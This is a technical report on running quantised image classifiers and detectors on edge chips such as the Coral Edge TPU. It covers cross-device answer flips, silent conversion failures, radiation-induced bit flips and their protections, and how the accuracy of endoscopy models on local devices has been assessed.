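| Processors compared | Integer kernel | Same answer, FP32 | Same answer, 8-bit |
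|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson board's CPU and Raspberry Pi 5 | the same | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| i.MX8M Nano and Raspberry Pi 5 | different | 1,000 | 965 |
| i.MX8M Nano and Intel Core i9 | different | 1,000 | 961 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 and Intel Core i9 | different | 1,000 | 958 |
| Jetson board's graphics processor and its own CPU | different | 1,000 | 961 |

With 8-bit numbers, two processors on one board disagreed on 39 images, while two separate boards with the same kernel agreed on every image. The FP32 model gave the same answers on every pair, so the test program was not causing the differences.

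Shin traces the disagreements to the step that rescales a layer's total to 8 bits. Suppose the exact result is very close to 7.5. One kernel may calculate 7.4999 and round it to 7, while another calculates 7.5001 and rounds it to 8. The next layer then receives different inputs, and after dozens of layers a close decision can change.

Shin also tried to remove the differences by making every scale a power of two, so that a chip could rescale by shifting binary digits. This method had worked in a separate experiment on a single graphics processor, but agreement between the Raspberry Pi and the Intel processor fell from 958 images to 919 or 869, depending on how Shin rounded the scales. The restriction made the 8-bit steps coarser, and the two kernels still did not calculate identically.

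Shin tested only one unit of each kind of hardware, and none had an Edge TPU. Only the i.MX8M Nano ran ONNX Runtime 1.17.1, so an old 8-bit routine may have caused some of its disagreements. The FP32 results don't rule this out, because an update can change the 8-bit routines without changing the FP32 ones.

A difference in version is a less likely explanation for the Intel result, since the Jetson's CPU and the Core i9 both ran version 1.23.2. The Jetson's CPU gave the same answers as the Raspberry Pi on every image, so if Shin used the same 1,000 images throughout, it must also have matched the Core i9 on 958 of them.

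### Why another study found identical 8-bit answers

Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, seem to contradict Shin. They compared Raspberry Pi computers that use three different generations of ARM processor. In their largest test, they ran two 8-bit image classifiers in TensorFlow Lite on a Raspberry Pi 4 and a Raspberry Pi 5. Each classifier's final outputs were identical to the last bit on both computers for all 500 images.

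The newer processor has an instruction that multiplies four pairs of integers and adds the products in one step. The older one lacks this instruction and has to use a different routine. Timing supports this, since 8-bit arithmetic made ResNet50V2 five times faster on the newer processor but no faster on the older one. Yet both routines add whole numbers exactly in a 32-bit total, so the order of the additions doesn't change the result.

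Some older Intel-type processors first add pairs of products in 16 bits, where the largest value is 32,767. The sum 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 is 36,900, so the processor clips it to 32,767. Shin's Core i9 lacks the newer instruction that avoids this problem, so clipping may have contributed to its disagreements.

The two studies agree on most points. Shin's perfect match was also between two ARM processors, and the other pairs included an Intel processor, a graphics processor and the i.MX8M Nano with its old software. Together the results suggest that different devices give identical 8-bit answers if they do the same arithmetic and round the same way, even if their code differs. The TensorFlow Lite result contradicts Shin's stronger claim that different kernels always lead to disagreements.

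Results conflict for one older ARM design, the Cortex-A53. Shin's i.MX8M Nano, which uses it, gave different answers from the Raspberry Pi 5 on 35 images. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra found no differences between that design and the Raspberry Pi 5's processor on 1,000 images, but they used a much smaller network. They also found that a standard ONNX Runtime package had no special routines for different ARM processors, so their devices may all have run the same code. Running Shin's ResNet-50 file on both processors with the same version of ONNX Runtime would help settle the question.

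Two devices can give the same answers as each other and still differ from the original model. In the TensorFlow Lite test, the 8-bit models assigned a different category than their FP32 originals did on 40 of 500 images for MobileNetV2 and 34 of 500 for ResNet50V2, and these differences were the same on both computers.

Neither study shows how closely an Edge TPU matches the ARM processor on its own board.

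### Conversions that fail without an error message

Some failures change far more than a few per cent of answers and still produce no warning. Shin quantised a ResNet-50 model and submitted it to Qualcomm's service for running models on its chips. The model compiled and ran without an error, but its accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.005. The same file scored 0.753 on a PC. According to Shin, Qualcomm's accelerator had ignored the scales in the file. When Shin quantised the model with Qualcomm's own tool instead, accuracy recovered to 0.735.

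A compiler from DEEPX, a Korean chip maker, rejected the same kind of file. This is inconvenient for the developer but much safer, because it leaves no compiled model to deploy.

Other silent failures come from the software around the model. In one of Shin's tests, ONNX Runtime used the ordinary processor because a library was missing, but still listed the graphics processor as available. The only sign was the time per image, which was 11.83 milliseconds instead of 0.41. Rane points out that a quantised LiteRT model can return its result as an 8-bit integer, and a program that doesn't convert it back to a decimal will treat the raw integer as a score.

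Changing how images are prepared can also reduce accuracy more than quantisation does. Shin found that changing how the program resized and cropped each image lowered accuracy by 1.07 points, while quantisation lowered it by 0.12 points.

Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Vendor-Guided Optimizations on Edge NPUs*, compared a basic 8-bit conversion with the chip makers' recommended settings for three models on four commercial accelerators. With the surrounding program unchanged, the recommended model settings improved both speed and accuracy in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and accelerator. With the makers' complete software, including its image preparation and its processing of the results, the system was faster in all 12 but less accurate than the basic version in 8.

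On the Hailo-8 accelerator, the recommended settings raised a detector's score from 41.7 to 43.3 out of 100, but the complete software lowered it to 39.2, a loss that testing the model alone would not have shown.

### Differences between cameras

Two devices can also give different answers because they receive different images. In a phone or an endoscopy unit, an image processor adjusts colour, reduces noise and sharpens edges before the image reaches the model.

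Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, measured this effect on phones that are now several generations old. They mounted five phones in front of a screen in a darkened room and used each one to photograph the same pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks. They then ran one MobileNetV2 model with fixed weights on all the photographs.

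Accuracy was between 59% and 64% for every phone. Yet on 14 to 17% of the pictures, the model was right with at least one phone's photograph and wrong with another's. This count leaves out pictures that the model got wrong on every phone, even if the wrong answers differed.

To find the cause, Cidon and colleagues varied one part of the process at a time. They could not swap the image processors inside the phones, so they processed the same raw photographs with two desktop programs.

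| What they varied | Pictures with both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Software that processed the raw photograph | 14.1% |
| Compression format, such as JPEG or PNG | 9.7% |
| JPEG compression quality | 7.6% |
| Phone that ran the model on identical image files | 0.6% |

The shares overlap, so they don't add up to the total. Even the 0.6% came from the images, because two of the phones decoded JPEG files differently from the others. With PNG files, which store the exact pixels, all the phones gave the same answers.

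The results do not apply directly to endoscopes, which have controlled lighting and dedicated video processors. They are still a good reason to test the camera and the model together, since a clinic may connect the same detector to several kinds of endoscopy unit.

Additional training can reduce the problem. Cidon and colleagues trained a model on Samsung photographs and taught it to give similar answers for the matching iPhone photographs. The share of pictures that the model got right from one phone but wrong from the other was 3.9%, compared with 7.2% after ordinary training on the Samsung photographs alone. Training with ten iPhone photographs per category worked almost as well, at 4.2%. Saving raw images on both phones and processing them identically helped much less.

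### What a 4% flip rate means for 10,000 cases

Suppose a device examines 10,000 still images and decides whether each shows a lesion. A flip rate of 4% means 400 changed decisions. With only two possible answers, every flip either fixes an error or introduces one. If 192 flips fix errors and 208 introduce them, accuracy falls by 0.16 percentage points, about as much as in Rane's ResNet-50 test.

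The effect on patients depends on which images flip. Assume that 1,000 of the images show a lesion and that the 400 flips fall as follows:

| Images | Errors introduced | Errors fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with a lesion | 60 lesions newly missed | 30 lesions newly found | Sensitivity falls by 3 points |
| 9,000 without a lesion | 148 new false alarms | 162 false alarms removed | Specificity rises by 0.16 points |

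Sensitivity is the share of true lesions the device flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases it does not flag. In this invented example, the device misses 30 more lesions than the original model, although overall accuracy has hardly changed. A test with only 100 lesions would show about six newly missed and three newly found, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test set therefore needs enough lesions as well as enough images.

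Many flips near the decision threshold will do no harm. Suppose the detector marks a polyp when its score is at least 0.50, and conversion lowers one frame's score from 0.51 to 0.49. If the polyp stays in view for three seconds at 60 frames a second, the detector has 180 chances to mark it. Missing the polyp in a few frames might make the rectangle around it flicker, but the doctor would still see the rectangle.

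A flat lesion at the edge of the picture may be visible for only a third of a second, or 20 frames. If the original model barely marked it in three of them, the same small change could remove all three marks. Doctors are also most likely to need help with difficult lesions like this. If software makes a decision from one still image, such as whether a polyp looks harmless enough to leave in place, one changed answer can change the treatment.

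For a video detector, the team should therefore count the lesions that gain or lose a useful mark, as well as the frames whose result changes. It should also check whether the changes are mostly in one direction. If the scores of nearly all small lesions fall a little, sensitivity will drop, and the team may need to lower the threshold or convert the model again.

### A test before release

The test should begin with identical tensors, the arrays of numbers that enter the model. The team prepares the test images once, saves the arrays and feeds the same files to each version. It compares the scores as well as the decisions, because a score can move a long way without crossing the threshold. Comparing the versions in pairs helps to locate a fault:

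| Comparison | Where to look if the answers differ |
|---|---|
| The original model, run twice | The test program |
| The original and the 8-bit file on a PC | Quantisation |
| The 8-bit file on a PC and the compiled file on the chip | The compiler or the two integer kernels |
| The compiled file, run twice on one device | A software bug or a random hardware fault |
| The compiled file on two devices of the same type | Software versions or a defective unit |

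The third comparison would have exposed DenseNet-169's unexplained loss of accuracy on the Edge TPU in the test by Vergani and colleagues. The team should also check the time per image, in case part of the model is running on the wrong processor.

In the next test, the team records identical scenes with the real camera. It can show recorded images on a screen, as Cidon and colleagues did, or move an endoscope through a model colon along a fixed path. The team first repeats each scene on the same equipment to measure normal variation, because even two photographs taken a second apart with one phone can produce different answers. It then changes the endoscopy unit or its image settings and checks whether the answers differ by more than that.

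If the device also saves the tensors that reach its model, the team can run the original model on the same tensors. Any difference between the two outputs then comes from the conversion. If both models give the same wrong answer, the team should check the camera, the image preparation and the original model. Screens and artificial colons cannot reproduce the imaging conditions of real clinics, so this test doesn't establish how accurate the product will be in a clinic.

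The last test is short, and the team can repeat it on every new file. Rane ran the original model on 2,000 training images not used for calibration or evaluation, and kept the 200 with the smallest margins. For a detector with a single score, the equivalent would be the 200 images closest to the alarm threshold, though Rane tested only classifiers.

These 200 inputs make a sensitive test because they are the ones most likely to flip. With LiteRT's 8-bit ResNet-50, 51 of them flipped, compared with 10 of 200 randomly chosen images. Each of the 40 converted image models with a flip rate of 0.5% or more flipped on at least one of the 200 inputs, while tests on random sets of the same size found no flips in about two of the 40. Ranking the conversions by their results on the 200 inputs also gave almost the same order as the full test.

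Rane's rule was to flag a conversion if even one of the 200 answers changed. That rule is too strict for an Edge TPU, since the chip runs only 8-bit models and every 8-bit image model in Rane's study changed at least 2% of decisions. It makes more sense to require that a new file not change many more of the 200 answers than a file that has already passed the full tests. Once the team has accepted a file, each device of the same type should reproduce its 200 answers exactly. Running the 200 inputs through InceptionV3 takes eight seconds at 40 milliseconds per image.

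The 200 close calls can't replace the full tests, because they greatly exaggerate the flip rate and may contain few examples of a rare lesion. The team should add some clear cases that the device must never get wrong.

Before seeing the results, the team should also set the limits for release: the lowest acceptable sensitivity and specificity on the device, and how many lesions the device may miss that the original model found. It should decide in advance what to do if a confident answer flips. If the team builds several versions with different calibration images and picks the best, it needs a fresh set of images for the final test. Otherwise, part of the winning version's score may be due to luck.

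## Hardware faults that change an answer without warning

A hardware fault can make the same model file on the same device give a different answer to the same input, often without an error message. Conversion and rounding change answers in a repeatable way, so a team can find those changes before release, but a hardware fault can occur at any time afterwards.

### How a bit flips

Particles from space hit the upper atmosphere and produce a shower of neutrons. About 13 neutrons reach each square centimetre of ground every hour, according to *Neutrons Sensitivity of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies on EdgeAI Accelerators* (Bodmann, Saveriano and colleagues, 2024). Most pass through a chip without effect. Occasionally one disturbs a transistor enough to turn a stored 0 into a 1, or causes a brief pulse of current that the circuit stores as if it were a real signal. The strike normally leaves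 no damage, and the next value written to the same place is correct.

A circuit that only just works at its rated speed can make the same error without any radiation. If the supply voltage dips, a signal may arrive after the clock tick, and the circuit keeps the old value. *Arbolta* (Redding, 2025) lists power fluctuations in low-power sensors as a cause of faults at the edge. Wear and manufacturing defects can also leave a permanent fault, which *DLAFI* (Sadati, Chan and colleagues, 2025) simulates in software.

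The size of the error depends on which bit flips. In an 8-bit number from 0 to 255, flipping the lowest bit turns 80 into 81, while flipping the highest turns it into 208.

A flipped bit may have no effect, for example because the program never uses the value again. It may also crash or hang the program, or the program may finish normally with a wrong output, which engineers call silent data corruption. A wrong output doesn't always change the decision. If a detector's score for a polyp falls from 0.83 to 0.82, the detector still marks the polyp. Researchers call such an error tolerable, and call an error critical if it changes the classification or detection.

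### Neutron-beam tests of Coral chips

A chip with 100 errors per billion hours averages one about every 1,100 years, so researchers use a neutron beam to speed up the test. Rech Junior, Malde and colleagues (2022), in *High Energy and Thermal Neutrons Sensitivity of Google Tensor Processing Units*, tested Coral USB accelerators at ChipIR, a British facility whose beam closely imitates atmospheric neutrons. In 241 hours, the chips received as many neutrons as they would in about 30 million years at sea level. A Raspberry Pi outside the beam controlled each chip, and the researchers counted every output that differed from the fault-free one.

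Dividing the number of errors by the number of neutrons per square centimetre gives the chip's cross-section, its error rate per particle. Multiplying this by the natural flux gives the failures per billion hours, or FIT:

FIT = cross-section × 13 × 10⁹

The table applies the formula to the cross-sections in Rech Junior and colleagues' chart. For the classifier ResNet-50, the measured cross-section for silent errors was 16.8 × 10⁻⁹ square centimetres, which gives 219 FIT. Rech Junior and colleagues report about 270 FIT, but in their text they round the cross-section to 19 × 10⁻⁹, which would give only 247.

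| Model | Task | Silent errors (FIT) | Share that were critical | Critical errors (FIT) | Crashes and hangs (FIT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | classification | 235 | 0.06% | 0.14 | 8.1 |
| ResNet-50 | classification | 219 | 0.11% | 0.24 | 7.3 |
| SSD MobileNet v2 | detection | 716 | 0.69% | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| SSDLite MobileDet | detection | 713 | 4.73% | 34 | 7.8 |

For the detectors, an error counted as critical if it changed the number of detected objects or their classes, or moved a bounding box so far that it overlapped the correct one by less than half.

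Tests of single convolutions, the basic operation in these networks, help explain why so few errors were critical. Most faults corrupted only one value in the output, and in 91% of the silent errors the value was off by exactly one. A classifier's answer stays correct as long as the right category still has the highest score. A detector also outputs coordinates, which are more sensitive to small errors.

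The critical shares for the two classifiers are based on very few events. If the 16 tests in the study received equal beam time, 0.06% corresponds to two or three changed answers for Inception v4, while the figure for MobileDet would be based on more than 500.

Rech Junior and colleagues also retrained MobileNet to recognise 14 kinds of object instead of 90. Silent errors fell by about 40%, and the team recommends training a model only on the categories it needs. But a larger share of the remaining errors were critical, meaning they changed the model's answer, so the rate of critical errors fell only from 4.9 FIT to between 4.1 and 4.9.

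In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Coelho, Sadati and colleagues (2026) exposed tensor processing units to neutrons, protons and heavy ions, and found that faults corrupt rectangular regions of a layer's output. The 2022 tests had also found such regions, but less often than single wrong values. A team that simulates faults by flipping one bit at a time may therefore underestimate the damage.

### What the rates mean for 10,000 devices

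At an illustrative rate of 100 FIT (100 silent errors per billion device-hours), a fleet of 10,000 devices running all year would have about nine silent errors. The devices run for a total of 10,000 × 8,760 = 87.6 million hours, and 87.6 million × 100 / 1 billion = 8.76.

With MobileNet's critical share of 0.69%, about 0.06 of these errors a year would change a detection, or one every 17 years. With MobileDet's share of 4.73%, one would change a detection every two and a half years. At MobileDet's own measured rate of 713 FIT, rather than 100 FIT, the fleet would have about 62 silent errors a year, three of which would change a detection.

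A device that analyses 60 frames a second all year makes about 1.9 billion decisions. If conversion to 8 bits changes 2% of them, that is 38 million changed decisions on one device, while neutrons change three a year across the whole fleet. For a video detector at ground level, brief neutron errors are a minor problem, and a team with limited time should spend it checking the conversion.

These figures cover only the accelerator, because the host computer was outside the beam. A complete device also has a processor and memory that neutrons can hit. Neutron flux rises with altitude.

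### Transformers, robots and other neutrons

In *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU* (2025), Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues repeated the beam test with six transformers that classify images. The larger of two standard designs had 5.3 times as many silent errors as the smaller, but was more accurate (97% against 93%). Few errors changed the classification, and when one did, the right category was still among the five highest-scoring.

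Coelho and colleagues irradiated parts of the model separately, collected the corrupted outputs and inserted them into the full model to find which part was most vulnerable. Errors in the patch embedding, the step that turns an image into the pieces a transformer compares, changed the classification in 15 to 20% of cases. Because every later layer depends on this step and it needs little computation, they suggest running it twice.

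Robot control gave much worse results. Bodmann and colleagues used the Edge TPU to control four simulated robots and found error rates as high as 176 FIT, with 114 FIT from silent errors and 62 FIT from crashes. They compare this with a limit of 10 FIT for safety-critical systems in cars. The humanoid robot ended 83% of its runs with silent errors early, usually because it fell. Another robot, based on a four-legged animal, always finished but often at the wrong speed or position.

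After a robot makes a wrong movement, its next calculation starts from the wrong position. A polyp detector gets a new image from the camera whatever its last answer was, so a brief error affects only that frame. The low shares of critical errors for image models therefore do not apply to a device that acts on its own answers.

Gabrisch, Steffens and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effect of 14 MeV Neutrons on Google Coral EdgeAI*, used neutrons of a single energy to test two classifiers and a model that outlines regions of an image. They found no wrong classifications and no serious errors in the outlines. Hardware errors were rarer than changes in the output, but some could make the device fail completely.

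### Faults that last

A flipped bit does more harm if it persists. The Edge TPU keeps a model's weights in its own memory between images, so a corrupted weight can affect every image until the software reloads the weights.

Radiation tests for spacecraft have found lasting faults in Edge TPUs. In *Recent Radiation Test Results on COTS AI Edge Processing ASICs*, Casey, Wyrwas and Austin (2022) exposed the chips to heavy ions and protons for NASA. Some faults caused wrong classifications that persisted, and others stopped the chip from communicating. They estimated that heavy ions in a high orbit would cause 0.017 such interruptions a day, or about one every two months. Some bits stayed stuck even after a power cycle at the highest ion energy transfer they tested, but they saw no stuck bits with protons.

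The 2026 study *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites* uses the Edge TPU as its reference chip, although it reports that the European Space Agency is still assessing the chip's tolerance to radiation.

The most worrying case involved a different accelerator, an open-source design called Tensil. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) describes a test in which Tensil classified ten images in rotation under a proton beam. During one fault, it assigned 39 consecutive inputs to a category that none of the ten images belonged to. The program kept running at normal speed, and the system log, a limited memory test and the power readings showed nothing unusual.

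All nine faults in that test began under a wide beam that hit the main chip, the memory and other parts of the board. None began under a narrower beam centred on the main chip. The source may therefore have been outside the chip, which is a reason to test the whole board.

News of a successful radiation test can leave out silent errors. Space Daily relays a chip maker's statement that its SAKURA-II accelerator suffered no destructive events in heavy-ion tests, but a chip that survives undamaged can still give wrong answers.

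### Heat, storage and loose connections

Ordinary faults may be more common than radiation faults. At 100 FIT, fewer than one device in a thousand has a silent neutron error each year, so if one device in a thousand develops a loose cable each year, loose cables are more common. That cable rate is assumed, and a maker would need its own repair records to know the real one.

An overheating chip usually lowers its clock speed or shuts down. If it slows down, its answers stay the same but arrive late. For example, if a detector needs 16 milliseconds per frame and the clock speed halves, it needs 32 and has to skip about every other frame of 60-frame-per-second video. The host computer may not be able to detect the overheating. QNAP's *Why can't I see the temperature of Coral USB TPU* explains that the USB accelerator does not pass its temperature to QNAP's storage servers. A device maker can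 add a separate temperature sensor and have the program record the time per frame.

Flash storage wears out, and a damaged cell can change a weight in the model file. Restarting does not help, because the device loads the same damaged file. A loose USB cable is more likely to cause a visible failure, since USB checks its data packets for errors. A bad camera connection is harder to notice, because a model that looks for polyps still processes a frozen or partly black picture and may output "no polyp".

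### Protections in a data centre

Servers commonly use error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits with each value. The usual version can correct one flipped bit and detect two. Server operators can also screen machines with test programs, remove the suspect ones and repeat a doubtful calculation on a spare machine.

Error-correcting memory does not protect the arithmetic. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, tested data-centre graphics processors in neutron beams. Error-correcting memory cut the total error rate about tenfold but did not reduce the critical errors. In some tests, up to 61% of the silent errors were critical, far more than on the Coral chips. A single particle could corrupt many values at once on the graphics processors.

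Google found a similar gap when it tested its data-centre TPU with protons for use in space. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) reports silent corruption about once per 14 to 20 rad (a unit of radiation dose), a detected but uncorrectable memory error about once per 44 rad, and a system crash once per 5,000 rad. Silent corruption was therefore at least 250 times as frequent as crashes.

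Checksums on the arithmetic can catch some of these errors. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption*, a 2026 paper on 8-bit calculations in graphics processors, compares sums calculated before and after a multiplication. Its two checks both caught every single-bit fault in 20 trials, but in another ten trials, one of them missed every fault confined to a single row. Rech Junior and colleagues also saw faults confined to a single row or column on Coral chips, although these were the least common pattern. Adding such checks to an Edge TPU would be difficult, because the host cannot read results between layers unless it runs part of the model itself.

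A chip maker can build protection into the hardware, but a company that buys finished chips cannot. In *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues simulated more than two million faults per application in a small commercial accelerator. The accelerator did not meet the strictest safety level for cars. Duplicating all of it would double its area, but they estimate that duplicating or hardening only the most sensitive parts would meet the standard with 38% more area.

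### Protections a small device can afford

A device maker can still add several software checks and a simple timer.

| Protection | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum on the stored weights | A model file damaged by failing storage | Damage after the weights reach the chip |
| Known-answer self-test | Lasting faults that affect the test inputs | A brief error between tests |
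| Watchdog timer | A program that crashes or hangs | A program that keeps running with wrong answers |
| Agreement across consecutive frames | A wrong answer in a single frame | A lasting fault or a frozen picture |

The device can calculate the checksum each time it starts and compare it with the stored value. The software can also remove flipped bits from the chip's own memory by reloading the weights between patients. Reloading a model that fills the Edge TPU's memory takes at least 11 milliseconds over a fast USB link.

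For a self-test, the maker stores a few inputs with the outputs that a healthy device gives. The self-test should compare scores as well as decisions, as in the test before release. InceptionV3 processes ten inputs in about 0.4 seconds. Running one stored input each minute during a procedure would take less than 0.1% of the chip's time and could expose a lasting fault within minutes. The inputs need to vary because a damaged weight may affect only some images.

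A watchdog timer restarts the device unless the program resets the timer at regular intervals. The timer would probably have missed the Tensil fault, because the program kept running. The maker can have the program reset the timer only while the self-tests pass, so that a device giving wrong answers also restarts.

Requiring two matching detections in three frames would remove most single-frame errors, but it would delay a new mark by at least one frame and could hide a lesion that the detector marks only in a few scattered frames. Neutron errors alone are too rare to justify that risk, so the team should adopt the rule only if it also reduces ordinary false alarms without missing lesions.

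The maker also has to decide what happens when a test fails. An endoscopy unit can switch off the markings and display a clear warning. Bodmann and colleagues recommend that a robot move to a safe position while its computer restarts. A fall detector has no such safe state, so it has to alert the staff.

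## Judging the accuracy of an endoscopy model on a local device

A device that reproduces its original model perfectly can still be a poor medical product, because the original model may miss lesions or mark healthy tissue as lesions. To measure these errors, a team has to compare the model's outputs with an independent diagnosis, usually a pathologist's examination of the tissue.

Still images provide the weakest evidence. A doctor has normally chosen and saved them, so they tend to be sharp, with the lesion in plain view. Recorded video adds motion blur, fluid, folds and long stretches of healthy tissue, but the software cannot influence the doctor in the recording. During a live examination, the doctor may overlook the software's mark, dismiss it, or look more closely and find something else nearby. The strongest evidence would show that fewer patients develop cancer or die of it. Showing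 this takes many years and a very large trial, so colonoscopy trials usually count the adenomas that doctors find.

### A Barrett's detector for the Edge TPU

In Barrett's oesophagus, acid reflux has changed the lining of the lower gullet, which slightly raises the risk of cancer. Doctors examine these patients regularly to catch early growths (neoplasia), which can be very hard to see. *Barrett's lesion detection using a minimal integer-based neural network for embedded systems* (2023) describes a model that detects and outlines neoplasia and can run in real time on a 2-watt Coral Edge TPU. It uses EfficientNet-Lite, the variant of EfficientNet for integer chips, and quantisation-aware training. The model is 5 MB and fits in the chip's memory.

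The model reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 95%. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with neoplasia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, so guessing gives 50%. Because the AUC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, a doctor cannot tell from it how many lesions the device will miss or how many false alarms it will raise.

For the outlines, the model's Dice score was 66.51%. This score compares the area marked by the model with the area marked by experts:

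Dice score = 2 × shared area / (model's area + experts' area)

If both areas cover 100 pixels, a score of 66.5% means they share about 67 pixels. The model draws its outline on a 32-by-32 grid, which is coarse but good enough to direct a doctor's attention. Both scores were comparable to those of full-precision models, including one ten times larger.

CADe 1.0, which uses a closely matching 8-bit network of about 5 MB, went through harder tests. In the Olympus-funded study *A deep learning system for detection of early Barrett's neoplasia* (2023), 112 endoscopists from six countries judged images and videos without the system, and again with it six weeks later. Their sensitivity rose from 74% to 88% on images and from 67% to 79% on video, while specificity hardly changed. Everyone used the system in the second round, so familiarity with the test may explain part of the gain.

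On the videos, the system alone found 91% of the neoplasia, 12 percentage points more than the doctors found with its help. The doctors must have rejected or overlooked some of its correct marks. The software's standalone sensitivity can therefore overstate what a doctor using it will find.

### Two classifiers on a powerful laptop

In *Edge Artificial Intelligence Device in Real-Time Endoscopy*, Gong and Bang (2025) describe a device from Hallym University in South Korea that classifies colon lesions. They tested it on 269 still images from hospitals that had not supplied training images. The device separated neoplastic lesions (cancers and growths that can become cancer) from other lesions with 95.5% accuracy (about 12 errors), and chose the correct category out of four with 82.9% accuracy (about 46 errors).

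Only 26 of the 269 images showed cancer or high-grade dysplasia, the last stage before cancer, so the test provides little evidence about the software's accuracy on the most dangerous lesions. Every image contained a lesion, so the test also didn't measure whether the software would find one during an examination.

The "edge device" has a laptop-class Intel processor and a high-end NVIDIA graphics card. It uses both 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point numbers and takes 2 to 3 milliseconds per image. Gong and Bang expect that pruning (removing less important weights) and quantisation would let the model run on cheaper hardware without losing much accuracy. They didn't test this, and EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 failed after 8-bit conversion, which is a good reason to test it first.

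Gong, Bang and Lee (2024), in *Edge Artificial Intelligence Device in Real-Time Endoscopy for Classification of Gastric Neoplasms*, tested the same university's stomach classifier in conditions closer to clinical practice, using it during live examinations at one hospital. They report 93.3% accuracy on 718 images, but only 22 of the images showed a neoplasm. A model that missed all 22 could still have scored 96.9% by correctly classifying the healthy and inflamed stomachs, so overall accuracy is almost useless for judging how well the classifier detects neoplasms.

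In one examination, the device first classified a lesion about 3 centimetres wide as early cancer, then as advanced cancer after it received more images. A test with one saved image per lesion would have recorded only one of those classifications.

### A network for a swallowed capsule

In capsule endoscopy, the patient swallows a camera that takes pictures for 8 to 11 hours as it passes through the gut. Transmitting every picture uses a lot of battery power. *WCE-SqueezeNet* (Busia, Pinna and Meloni, 2026) proposes a network that would run inside the capsule and send only suspicious pictures. The network takes 61 milliseconds per picture and uses 30.6 milliwatts on GAP9, a small multi-core chip.

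Busia and colleagues report headline accuracies of 98.88%, 90.2% and 80.4% on three sets of images. They measured all three with the FP32 model, although the chip runs an 8-bit version. The 90.2% also includes a correction step that takes a vote across five consecutive frames. The table gives the results without voting. Its last two columns, calculated from the counts in the paper, show the share of polyp images that the model labelled as polyps.

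| Test images | Accuracy, FP32 | Accuracy, 8-bit | Polyps labelled correctly, FP32 | Polyps labelled correctly, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 selected images | 98.88% | 98.75% | 96.5% | 96.0% |
| 51,519 video frames | 89.3% | 87.6% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| 992 polyp images from other collections | 80.4% | 79.7% | 80.4% | 79.7% |

The choice of test images mattered much more than the conversion. The last set contains only images of polyps, so its "accuracy" is sensitivity, which does not measure false alarms.

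On the video frames, the 8-bit model labelled fewer polyps correctly, mainly because it mislabelled more of them as ulcers. This would do little harm in a capsule that transmits any frame with a suspected disease. The 8-bit model flagged 89.7% of the polyp frames with some disease, slightly more than the original model's 88.3%. It also flagged 7.5% of the normal frames, compared with 6.3% for the original. The conversion therefore made the model more likely to raise an alarm, which the accuracy figures don't show.

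Accuracy on selected images can be misleading. An earlier version of the network classified 99.6% of them correctly, but when Busia and colleagues ran it on six videos of normal tissue, it classified only 38% of the frames correctly and raised false alarms on the rest. After they retrained it with frames from the same video collection, accuracy on the six videos rose to 99%. These were ordinary colonoscopy videos, so the network still needs to be tested on capsule video.

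Missed frames matter more in a capsule than in a colonoscopy, because the doctor never sees the frames the capsule doesn't transmit. Busia and colleagues estimate that sending only flagged frames would save 90% of the transmission energy, or 44% once the network's energy use is included. They acknowledge that a capsule might be easier to trust if it also continuously transmitted a few frames regardless of the network's output.

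### Whether the accuracy came from the device

Of these studies, only the one on the stomach classifier clearly measured accuracy on the device itself.

| System | Strongest evidence | Source of the accuracy figures |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett's model for the Edge TPU | Images | The 8-bit model, but possibly on a workstation before compiling |
| CADe 1.0 | Recorded video, judged by doctors with and without the system | The 8-bit system, on an unspecified processor |
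| Colon classifier | Still images | Unclear whether the original model or the faster version on the laptop |
| Stomach classifier | Images from live examinations | The laptop in the examination room |
| Capsule network | Recorded video | Separate FP32 and 8-bit results; the chip supplied the speed and power figures |

This is a serious gap for the Edge TPU model, because in the particle-physics test by Vergani and colleagues, one quantised network was 25 points less accurate on the chip than on the workstation.

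### Poor images and unfamiliar equipment

The developers trained CADe 1.0 on high-quality images taken by experts at specialist hospitals. But most patients with Barrett's oesophagus see a general endoscopist, whose images may be blurred or show tissue with mucus still on it. The developers tested the system on sets of three frames from the same place in the same patient, one each of high, moderate and low quality. They also tested a successor, CADe 2.0.

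| Image quality | CADe 1.0, sensitivity | CADe 1.0, specificity | CADe 2.0, sensitivity | CADe 2.0, specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 93% | 67% | 94% | 82% |
| Moderate | 75% | 72% | 82% | 84% |
| Low | 61% | 77% | 78% | 89% |

The two systems found almost the same share of neoplasia on the best images, but on the worst images the older system missed 39% and the newer one 22%. A hospital that had seen only the results on the best images might have concluded that the upgrade would reduce false alarms but find no more lesions.

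The endoscopy unit's settings also affected the results. Olympus units have 16 settings for sharpening the picture and increasing its contrast, and technicians often choose one without the doctor's knowledge. When the developers applied all 16 to the same images, the middle half of the specificity results ranged from 68% to 78% for CADe 1.0 and from 83% to 87% for CADe 2.0.

The definition of a detection can change a model's measured sensitivity. The developers normally counted a lesion in a video as detected if the system flagged it continuously for one second, which gave CADe 1.0 a sensitivity of 87% on expert recordings. When they required four seconds, its sensitivity fell to 54%, while CADe 2.0 still reached 82%. Published sensitivities for video are comparable only if they were measured with the same rule.

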